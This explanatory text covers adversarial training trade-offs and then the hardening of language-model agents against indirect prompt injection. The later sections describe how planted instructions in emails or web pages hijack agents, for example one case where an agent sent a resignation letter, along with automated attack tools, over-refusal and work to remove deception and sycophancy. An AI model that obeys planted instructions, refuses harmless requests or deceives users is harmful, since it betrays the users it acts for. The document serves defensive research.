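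Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, attribute the fall in performance on ordinary inputs to conflicting gradients. Many teams train on a weighted average of the nominal loss (the loss on ordinary inputs) and the loss on attacks. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to lower that loss fastest. Suppose a network has two weights, and the moves that lower the losses fastest are (3, 1) for the nominal loss and (−2, 2) for the loss on attacks. The equally weighted average is (0.5, 1.5). A small fraction of that move lowers the nominal loss less than a third as much as the same fraction of (3, 1). If the second move is three times as large, (−6, 6), the average becomes (−1.5, 3.5), and a small step in that direction raises the nominal loss.

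Xue and colleagues found that the conflict between the gradients grows with the attack budget. They replaced the fixed weight with one that depends on how strongly the gradients conflict, and report a better balance than with fixed weights, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning a small part of a network. Their account explains how the loss arises but not whether it is avoidable. The gradients would also conflict on every weak feature in the toy problem.

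Researchers also disagree about which training examples lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, conclude that training made the network too insensitive to hard attacks, which put the decision boundary in the wrong place. They found that attacks that still succeeded changed the network's internal response to an image less than attacks the network resisted. This contrasts with a common view that the network hasn't learned the hardest attacks well enough. Their remedy is to make the network's response change smoothly as an image approaches the boundary.

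In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the role of images near the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual attack budget of 8/255 and identified the images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. When they weakened the training attacks on these images to 0.8/255 or removed the attacks, nominal accuracy changed but robustness barely did, and a moderate attack gave a better result. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

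A plausible reason is that a full-strength attack will probably change the model's label for an image that close to the decision boundary however the model is trained, so training on the attacked image distorts the boundary and adds little robustness. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent evidence, but their claim that part of the usual loss in performance on ordinary inputs brings no robustness can be tested.

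These explanations can all be partly right. On curated photographs at the usual attack budgets, too little data probably causes most of today's loss, because nominal and robust accuracy have risen together as training sets grew. The 280 or so images that change class under attack suggest that more data can't remove all of the loss. The unavoidable loss could be much larger for tasks whose classes overlap or for larger budgets.

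### Choosing the balance with TRADES

A network can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the ordinary image, or it may be right until the attack changes its answer. The 2018 PGD network on RobustBench got 12.9% of images wrong from the start and lost another 43.1% to attacks. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each kind of error its own term:

loss = (error on the ordinary image) + β × KL(p‖p′)

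Here p is the network's prediction for the ordinary image and p′ its prediction for the attacked one. KL measures how much the two predictions disagree, and AugMix's consistency loss also uses it. The attack searches for the change within the budget that maximizes KL. The weight β sets how much training favors stable answers over correct answers on ordinary images.

Consider two networks that classify an image of a 30 km/h sign as "30" or "80". Network A gives "30" a probability of 90% on the ordinary image and 70% under attack. Network B gives it 80% and 75%.

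| Network | Error on the ordinary image | KL | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.116 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

At β = 1, the loss is slightly lower for A, which is better on the ordinary image. At β = 6, a common setting, it is much lower for B. In Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

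TRADES mostly lets a team choose how much ordinary accuracy to trade for robustness, and improves the trade-off itself only a little. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 with several methods under identical conditions, without data augmentation. Plain PGD training reached 66.0% nominal and 17.8% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 67.1% and 18.9%. Adding *adversarial weight perturbation*, which temporarily shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update, raised TRADES to 67.9% and 27.3%. The perturbation makes the network less sensitive to small weight changes, and here it improved robustness much more than switching from PGD to TRADES did.

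The second term of TRADES doesn't use the label, so a team can apply it to unlabelled images, or to images that an ordinary network has labelled, an approach called *robust self-training*.

### More data, and a regulariser that stopped helping

Extra real or generated images have brought the largest improvements on the leaderboards, but they require a very large amount of computation. Ordinary data augmentation also varies the training set and takes much less computation. Kozyra and Reinert measured its effect on TRADES while testing their own method, TASER.

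TASER adds a penalty to the training loss. A separate diffusion model estimates the direction in which an image would become more or less typical of the training set, and the penalty discourages the classifier's output from varying too much along that direction or curving sharply. Without augmentation the idea worked well. Across five attack-training methods, it raised the average accuracy under two kinds of attack by 6.3 points and lowered nominal accuracy by 0.5. The researchers then repeated the TRADES runs with augmentation:

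| Augmentation | TRADES, nominal | TRADES, robust | With TASER, nominal | With TASER, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 22.0% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Horizontal flips | 72.3% | 28.7% | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Flips and random crops | 74.1% | 34.4% | 61.9% | 25.7% |

Flips and crops alone raised accuracy by 6.9 points on ordinary images and 12.4 points under attack. With them in place, TASER lost 12.2 points on ordinary images and 8.7 under attack. Even its best accuracy under attack was lower than that of plain TRADES with full augmentation. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that their diffusion model's estimates no longer fit the altered images, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

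Two of their comparisons also included the same TRADES setup without augmentation, which reached 18.9% robust accuracy in one and 22.0% in the other. A gain of a point or so, such as TASER's with flips, could therefore be chance. A team should test any new remedy with the full training recipe it plans to use, because an improvement on a stripped-down recipe may vanish or reverse.

### Smaller budgets for some images

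The simplest version of this remedy is a smaller budget for everything, if the real attackers are weaker than the standard benchmark assumes. A more selective version reduces the budget only where a full attack does harm:

1. Attack each training image with a small fraction of the budget.
2. If the network was already wrong about the image, train on the unaltered image or use an ordinary attack loss.
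3. If the weak attack changes a correct answer, train on the weak attack.
4. If the answer survives, train on a full-strength attack.

Wang and colleagues combine this scheme with a second idea. They make two augmented versions of each image, attack both, and average the two attacked images. They then train the network so that its prediction for this average matches the average of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. They report better nominal and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 newer ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Researchers haven't settled on how to treat images near the boundary, and some give them more weight instead of weaker attacks. The extra attack in step 1 lengthens training.

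### Replaying ordinary data

Fine-tuning a trained network on failures alone can make it lose skills that the new data do not exercise. This is called *forgetting*, and the usual defence is *replay*, mixing ordinary examples into every training batch. With a failure weight of w = 0.2, a batch of 128 contains about 102 ordinary images and 26 failures. The replayed sample should cover all the conditions in which the system operates, including rare ones, because the network can forget any that are missing. If the original data are no longer available, the team can collect new unlabelled ordinary images and penalise the network for departing from the predictions it made on them before fine-tuning.

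Replay works well against shifts such as nightfall, because learning to detect pedestrians at night gives the network no reason to lose its ability to detect them by day. Braun and colleagues found that mixing day and night images barely changed their pedestrian detector's daytime miss rate. Replay does much less against the loss from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy on unattacked images still fell when every batch also contained such images. In their toy problem, ordinary examples push the network to use the weak features while attacked examples push it to ignore them, and the result is a compromise.

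### Combining a standard and a robust network

A team can also keep two networks and average their predicted probabilities:

p = (1 − α) × p(standard) + α × p(robust)

Suppose α, the robust network's weight, is 0.6. If the robust network gives "30" a probability of 85% and "80" a probability of 10%, its lead of 75 points counts for 0.6 × 75 = 45. The standard network can favor "80" by at most 0.4 × 100 = 40, so even a successful attack on it can't change the answer. If the robust network gives 50% and 40%, its lead counts for only 6, and the standard network usually determines the answer. That helps on ordinary images, where the standard network is more accurate, but is dangerous under attack. The method therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its right answers and hesitant about its wrong ones.

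In 2024, Bai and colleagues reported that MixedNUTS, a method of this kind that also adjusts the robust network's confidence, raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 inputs by nearly 8 points and lowered robust accuracy by less than 1 point. But the team has to run two networks on every input, and its tests need to attack the combined system, since an attacker would.

For some shifts, the system can switch between models trained for different conditions. A car can detect whether it is dark, so it could use a day-trained detector by day and a night-trained one at night. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, this would have missed fewer pedestrians at night than using one detector trained on both day and night images, and no more by day.

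### What adversarial training did to robots

Accuracy on separate images is only a rough guide to how a robot behaves, because the robot acts on a stream of inputs and its errors have consequences. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network reads the person's gestures from a camera and switches the robot on or off. Another turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay".

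Researchers trained a robot's gesture network with single-step attacks at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%, respectively. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one in which the person wore a surgical mask. Misread gestures wrongly switched the robot on or off 2, 2 and 18 times. The 5.6-point fall in accuracy did not increase these errors, but the 26.5-point fall made the robot unreliable. That larger loss gave protection only against a very small attack, since people can't see a change of 2 levels.

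The laser network was trained with a variant of adversarial training that has a mathematical guarantee. This variant replaces the small region around each training example with a region of dangerous readings, and trains the network never to answer "forward" inside it. At level 1, the region includes readings where at least three neighbouring laser beams show an object within 20 centimetres. At level 2, one beam is enough. Level 3 also allows the other beams a wider range of readings.

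| Training | Accuracy on ordinary readings | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At level 1, the robot failed to drive around boxes and down a narrow hallway. At levels 1 and 2, it failed only while moving forward, close to the edge of the forbidden region, whereas the gesture network made errors in all kinds of scenarios. The ordinary network completed every task, but an attack on its readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The guaranteed networks were immune to this attack.

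Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training caused a net loss in the robot's performance. Their test was small, with only seven scenarios, and none included an attack, so it measured the drawbacks of robustness and left out most of the benefit.

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 networks to test whether newer methods changed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation.

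On the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. The training data covered summer and winter, and each network drove 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and night. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Larger networks and transformers withstood heavy attack training better than the small baseline did, but no network drove safely at large budgets. Attack training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn, so robustness to attacks did not carry over to a change of season. Normally trained networks drove best across the four conditions.

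Gesture recognition improved much more. The researchers measured nominal accuracy on 459 newly collected images and robust accuracy on a validation set attacked with a budget of 8 steps, averaging over five runs:

| Network | Training budget | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | none | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
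| ResNet-50 | 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, weight perturbation | 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Robust accuracy can exceed nominal accuracy here because the nominal column uses newly collected images, which are harder. Several larger ResNets collapsed at a budget of 8, scoring about 42% on the new images, roughly what a network would get by always answering "idle". Weight perturbation fixed this problem for the largest transformer but not for the ResNets, so the gain came from combining a large pretrained transformer with the better training method.

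The third task used the laser network with its guarantee. Making the network up to 16 times as large raised accuracy by a few points, but training for safety level 1 still lowered accuracy by about 6 points. No guaranteed network reached the 80% accuracy that earlier tests on the physical robot had suggested was necessary.

Lechner and colleagues still judged that the loss on ordinary inputs outweighed the gain in robustness. Their gesture results look better than that judgment suggests, since the best attack-trained network came within 5.2 points of the best ordinary one and close to the 90% that the task seems to need. The driving results support their caution much more strongly. A larger pretrained network might do better on the driving task today than the networks in their 2022 study did, but a team would have to test that in a simulator or on the vehicle.

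### When retraining pays

Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often the system meets the inputs that retraining improves. Let s be the share of inputs that are shifted or attacked, Δn the accuracy that retraining loses on nominal inputs, and Δs the accuracy it gains on shifted ones. Retraining prevents s × Δs errors per input and adds (1 − s) × Δn. It pays when

s × Δs > (1 − s) × Δn

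and solving for s gives

s > Δn / (Δn + Δs)

Suppose retraining loses 2.6 points on nominal inputs and gains 15 points on shifted ones. Retraining then improves average performance only if more than 2.6 / 17.6 = 14.8% of inputs, or about one in seven, are shifted.

Errors rarely cost the same. If a failure on a shifted input does c times as much harm as one on a nominal input, the gain counts c times and the rule becomes

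s > Δn / (Δn + c × Δs)

With c = 10, the threshold falls to 2.6 / 152.6 = 1.7%. The harm each kind of failure does often matters more than another point of accuracy, and a team should agree on how to weigh the two before it sees the results, so that nobody chooses weights to favour a particular model.

The same rule can guide the choice of β in TRADES. Raising β from 1 to 6 lost 3.7 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gained 7.5 on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than a third of the inputs. For the gesture network, the ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 4 makes fewer total errors than the best ordinary network only if attackers alter more than 25% of the inputs. For the large transformer trained with weight perturbation, that threshold is 5.5%. Better training methods lowered the threshold more than fourfold, even though the best ordinary network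 was still more accurate on ordinary images.

The inputs to the rule are estimates, so the threshold is uncertain too. If the nominal loss in the first example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.6 points, the threshold could range from 9.6% to 19.4%. A team can estimate the share s for night driving from its own logs, but s is hard to estimate for attacks because attackers respond to what works. A system that nobody attacks today may attract attacks once someone publishes a method that beats it.

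For machines that act, the rule should count failed tasks instead of misclassified inputs. The laser-guided robot completed 7 of 7 scenarios with ordinary training and 5 of 7 at safety level 1, a loss of 28.6 points. If an attack would make the ordinary robot fail every scenario while the level 1 robot still completed 5 of 7, a gain of 71.4 points, then level 1 training is worthwhile only when attackers interfere with more than 28.6% of runs. If driving into a person is 100 times as bad as getting stuck in a hallway, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

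## Hardening language-model agents against prompt injection

An attacker who fools a language-model agent may get it to send an email or move money, whereas one who fools an image classifier gets a wrong label. The agent reads the user's request, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a mail program or a web browser, and reads what they return to decide what to do next. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants an instruction in the material that a tool returns, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. The model receives the request and the planted instruction as text in the same input, and language models can't reliably tell the two apart.

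Refusing is not enough to defend against prompt injection, because the user's own request is harmless and still needs to be carried out. In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the user asks a chat model for something harmful, and refusal is the right answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email that also contains a planted instruction to send money to a stranger. An agent that stops when it notices the planted instruction protects the user's money but leaves the invoice unpaid. To complete the task, it has to ignore that instruction and use the rest of the email.

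Attack success rate and benign utility don't measure whether an agent under attack still finishes the user's task, so researchers also report *utility under attack*, the share of attacked tasks in which it does. This measure can mislead by itself, because an agent that pays the user's invoice but also follows an injected instruction to pay a stranger still counts as having finished the task.

### More successful attacks, weaker defence

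Developers usually harden an agent by running an automated attack tool against it in a sandbox, then retraining the agent on every attack that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best tool for this is the one that breaks the agent most often, using two leading tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool is a language model trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores the model's outputs, here mainly on whether the attack worked, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

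PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. The sandbox held 560 pairs of tasks, one from the user and one from the attacker, taken from AgentDyn, a simulated set of shopping, GitHub and everyday jobs. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama-8B the success rates were much closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

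The researchers then retrained each model on each collection, once by supervised training and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the retrained models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, with three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed set of prepared texts, and the other two were searches that rewrote an attack up to about 250 times per task. The table shows the highest of the three attack success rates and the benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Before retraining, benign utility was 61.86% for Qwen3-4B and 40.21% for Llama-8B.

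| Model and retraining | Worst-case attack success, RL-Hammer data | Worst-case attack success, PISmith data | Benign utility, RL-Hammer data | Benign utility, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.64% | 60.82% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.77% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% |

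PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but there were only 40 test tasks. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 tasks against 11, and the other three settings differ by one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce. The results are good evidence that a higher success rate in the sandbox doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training data in general.

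He et al. tested only 40 tasks because running both searches on all 420 attacked tasks they had sampled from AgentDojo for their fixed-attack tests could take 209,160 agent runs per defence. They chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe a stress test and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed overall. The "worst case" is the success rate of the best single attack. A real attacker could try all three attacks on each task, and the share of tasks broken by at least one may be higher.

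### Few strategies, many wordings

He and colleagues think the collections were repetitive. Rewarding a tool for success doesn't push it to search further once it finds a trick that works. Both tools also have a reward term for variety, but that term measures variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy it with superficial changes to the text while using the same trick. The result resembles the thousands of near-copies that an image fuzzer produces from a few originals.

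To test the explanation, the researchers sorted each tool's successful attacks by strategy, the way an attack draws the agent away from the user's task. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the strategies found so far accounted for a set of attacks the tool had never produced. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stalled or drifted down after roughly the first fifth of the run.

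A language model did the scoring, and nobody has checked its scores against human ones. He and colleagues also say they haven't shown that repetition is the only cause of the gap. Repetition is still the most plausible cause available, since it explains why thousands of additional successes on Qwen3-4B helped so little.

### Supervised or reinforcement training

Both kinds of retraining lowered benign utility, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-4B completed 60 of the 97 ordinary tasks before retraining and between 48 and 59 afterward. Llama-8B dropped from 39 to between 15 and 29.

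In supervised training, the developer records what the original agent does on a clean task, plants an attack in the same material, and trains the agent to take the recorded actions despite the attack. The loss is the sum of −log(p) over the recorded actions, where p is the probability the agent assigns to each action when the attack is present. An action with a probability of 90% adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.3. This method doesn't teach the agent what to do once it has strayed from the recorded actions. He and colleagues suspect that the agent also learns to stop whenever ordinary text is phrased as a command.

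In reinforcement training the agent works through the attacked task itself and gets a score at the end:

score = (user's task done) × (1 − attacker's task done)

Each bracketed item is 1 or 0, so the agent earns the reward only if it completes the user's task and does not carry out the attacker's. About a quarter of the training tasks are ordinary ones, so that the agent keeps practicing them. In every comparison in the study, reinforcement training preserved more benign utility than supervised training on the same data, but it also left a higher attack success rate.

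Some of that extra safety may come from the agent failing at tasks in general. After supervised training, Llama-8B finished only 15 or 16 of 97 ordinary tasks, and an agent that seldom finishes anything will seldom finish the attacker's task either. In reinforcement training, an agent that ignores the attack but gives up early scores 0, the same as an agent that obeyed the attacker. The two failures need different corrections, but a single score for the whole run doesn't show which steps were at fault.

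### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, changes both stages. Its attack tool runs for 250 training steps, and every successful attack goes through the following procedure:

1. A small language model writes a short explanation of how the attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. The program turns the explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar explanations close together.
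3. *Sparse dictionary learning* compresses all the vectors collected so far into 32 basic strategies, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each explanation.
4. For a new attack, the program finds the basic strategies that best reconstruct it, and a larger language model grades how completely they explain it. The grade becomes a score from 0 (a new strategy) to 1 (fully familiar).
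5. The attack earns a coverage reward of 1 minus that score if it worked, and nothing if it failed.

A successful attack with a familiarity score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, while one that scores 0.25 gets 0.75. The attack must work to be rewarded, because otherwise the tool could get the reward with nonsense, which would also look unfamiliar. Every 25 steps the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old attacks and adding the newer ones that scored below 0.5. Without the new entries the tool could repeat one novel trick for the rest of the run, and without the old ones it could return to earlier tricks.

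The tool succeeded on 70.54% of the pairs with Qwen3-4B and 41.07% with Llama-8B, more than either rival. Its attacks also explained the unseen set far better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. Retraining on them gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings. The rate for Qwen3-4B was 20% after reinforcement training and 2.5% after supervised training, and the rate for Llama-8B was 10% and 5%, respectively. However, supervised training lowered Llama-8B's benign utility to 29.90%.

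However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. PIPETTE's tool worked on 12 task pairs at each step, while the other two worked on four. Over 250 steps, that makes 3,000 visits to the 560 pairs instead of 1,000, so its attacks probably covered a wider range of tasks regardless of the reward's effect. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools differ in sampling and in the amount of data they collected. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It compared runs of one attack tool with and without a similar reward, and found that wider coverage was associated with a lower success rate for held-out attacks after a defender had trained on the results.

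### Scoring single tokens

The second stage of PIPETTE retrains the agent by reinforcement learning, with two additions meant to protect its ordinary work. In the first, the agent writes out two checks before it acts. It notes whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or tries to redirect it, and it confirms that every planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Outside material may supply facts for that goal, such as the amount on an invoice, but may not set a new goal. A language-model judge scores whether the agent made both checks properly.

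The second addition gives credit to individual *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time. During training the developer knows exactly which text the attacker planted. The program can therefore take what the agent has just written and ask how probable each token would have been in two other situations, one where a note tells the agent to ignore the planted text and one where a note tells it to obey. The token's score is

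log(probability with the "ignore" note / probability with the "obey" note)

A token with a probability of 60% under the first note and 20% under the second scores log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes it more likely. A token with 10% and 40% scores about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. A word that is equally probable under both, such as "the", scores 0. The program then subtracts the batch average from these scores, caps them, and adds a small fraction of each to the score for the whole run. Comparing two notes in the same format cancels most of the effect of simply having a note.

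The researchers removed the additions one at a time on Qwen3-4B, testing against one fixed type of attack:

| Training | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Score for the whole run only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

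Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks provided nearly all of the protection against this attack. The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task despite the attack. The token scores account for the final increase in benign utility, from 59 to 63 tasks out of 97. That is a small margin, and the final agent's three-task lead over the untrained one is too small to count as an improvement, so the full method probably left benign utility about the same.

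### How the full method compares

He and colleagues also ran the complete system on larger models and compared it with two other defences that retrain the model, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was already trained to rank the user's instructions above those in outside text. The table gives results for the stronger of the two searches on the same 40 tasks.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
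|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Maker's training only | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.48% |

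The undefended Qwen3.6-27B is by far the best agent here, and the attack succeeded against it four times as often as against Llama-8B. Carrying out an attacker's task also takes skill, so a weak agent may look safe because it tries the task and fails.

These are large improvements, but the test attacks were weaker than those a determined attacker could mount. The searches used a 4-billion-weight model to write attacks, stopped after about 250 tries, and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. The training and test benchmarks also overlap somewhat, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. They share general tools such as email and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar. The attack tool also ran only once, against the original agent, so the training never included weaknesses that exist only in the hardened one. Gao and colleagues' Sensei did better on images by repeating the search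 as the network changed, which may also work for agents.

An alternative to retraining is to put a filter in front of the model. PromptGuard is a classifier that checks each tool result and discards the whole result if it looks like an attack. Against one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, it held the attack success rate to 0.24%. But the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 31.90% with no defence and 58.10% after PIPETTE, because the filter discarded the content the agent needed, such as an invoice, along with the planted instruction. Averaged over five types of attack, the agent finished more tasks (25.52%), but more attacks succeeded (10.29%).

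The filter caused no visible loss on unattacked tasks, where benign utility was 63.92% with it and 61.86% without. A team that tested only ordinary tasks and attack success would have missed the problem. An attacker can also easily stop the agent from working, since any text that trips the filter is enough.

CaMeL instead has one model write the plan from the user's request alone, before either model reads outside material. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the data from that material. With Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time on average, and the agent finished 37.05% of attacked tasks. CaMeL struggles with tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents.

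### What developers report

The companies that run these agents follow the same two stages at a much larger scale and publish less detail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's routine for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before committing to an attack, this model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the draft several times. This gives the company's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who never see the agent's private reasoning.

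When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently beat it. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. The attacker found strategies that were absent from human testing and outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. The post doesn't report attack success rates before or after retraining, or performance on ordinary tasks, so how much the retraining helped is unclear. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks.

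In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind describes retraining Gemini on attacks generated against it. It reports that Gemini 2.5 was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.0, with no noticeable loss in general ability. The two versions differ in much besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from it. Google DeepMind also says that the problem requires several layers of defence.

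Anthropic reports far more numbers in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), both with and without its additional safeguards. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, both using extended thinking. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one did. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser.

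| Setting | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

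The two figures in a cell can differ widely. In coding, only 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45, but those successes were spread across a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios broken matters more to an attacker who can try 200 times. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't try that often without raising suspicion, and don't know the exact setting they are attacking.

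The safeguards in coding and computer use are *probes*, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser, a classifier also blocks dangerous-looking actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both. Together, these safeguards improved Opus 4.8's robustness more than the move to Opus 5 did. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% of such scenarios, by the statistical rule of three. Anthropic's tables also don't show how many legitimate actions the classifier blocked, which the PromptGuard results suggest is the first thing to check about any filter.

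Robustness in one setting is a poor guide to robustness in another. With safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, let through 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. The coding test may also overstate Opus 5's robustness, because Anthropic reused an attacker it had trained against earlier models.

On one benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so the successes must cluster in certain scenarios. This is mildly good news for developers, since a cluster of failures with one cause is easier to collect and train on than failures scattered at random.

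### Over-refusal

In chat models, the corresponding drawback is *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on many refusals of questions about killing people may refuse a question about killing a frozen computer program. Researchers have observed this trade-off in training against both jailbreaks and injections, according to He and colleagues, who note that safety tuning against jailbreaks worsened performance on harmless prompts. In their 2026 measurements of agents, Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD finished about nine fewer ordinary tasks in every hundred than the original model, and Llama-8B with Meta-SecAlign finished about ten fewer. Not all of these failures were refusals, because an agent can also fail by calling the wrong tool.

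Harmless requests are so common that even a tiny rise in over-refusal can outweigh a real gain in safety. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, raising refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 99% blocks 90 more of them, but raising refusals of harmless ones from 0.1% to 0.5% blocks 3,996 more. That may be worthwhile for dangerous chemistry but isn't for mildly rude jokes, so developers need to weigh the categories separately.

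The remedy for excessive caution is to add similar but harmless requests to the training data for each harmful one, with helpful answers as their labels. An agent also needs training on ordinary documents that contain commands, such as a meeting invitation that tells readers to reply by Friday. The test set needs held-out examples of both kinds, because a general mix of everyday questions contains too few borderline cases to reveal the problem.

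### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Finding a way to train out a failure without causing new damage takes a lot of trial and error. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a study in which Claude did this work as an automated researcher. The study covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, Claude looked for further training that would remove the behaviour from a language model, and improved its methods through repeated testing.

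A search of this kind can easily find a recipe that only improves the score it is searching on. The study therefore tested the repairs in several ways:

- on the benchmark for the failure that Claude was trying to fix
- on measures of general capability
- on other alignment benchmarks, which the researchers withheld from Claude during the search
- in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour
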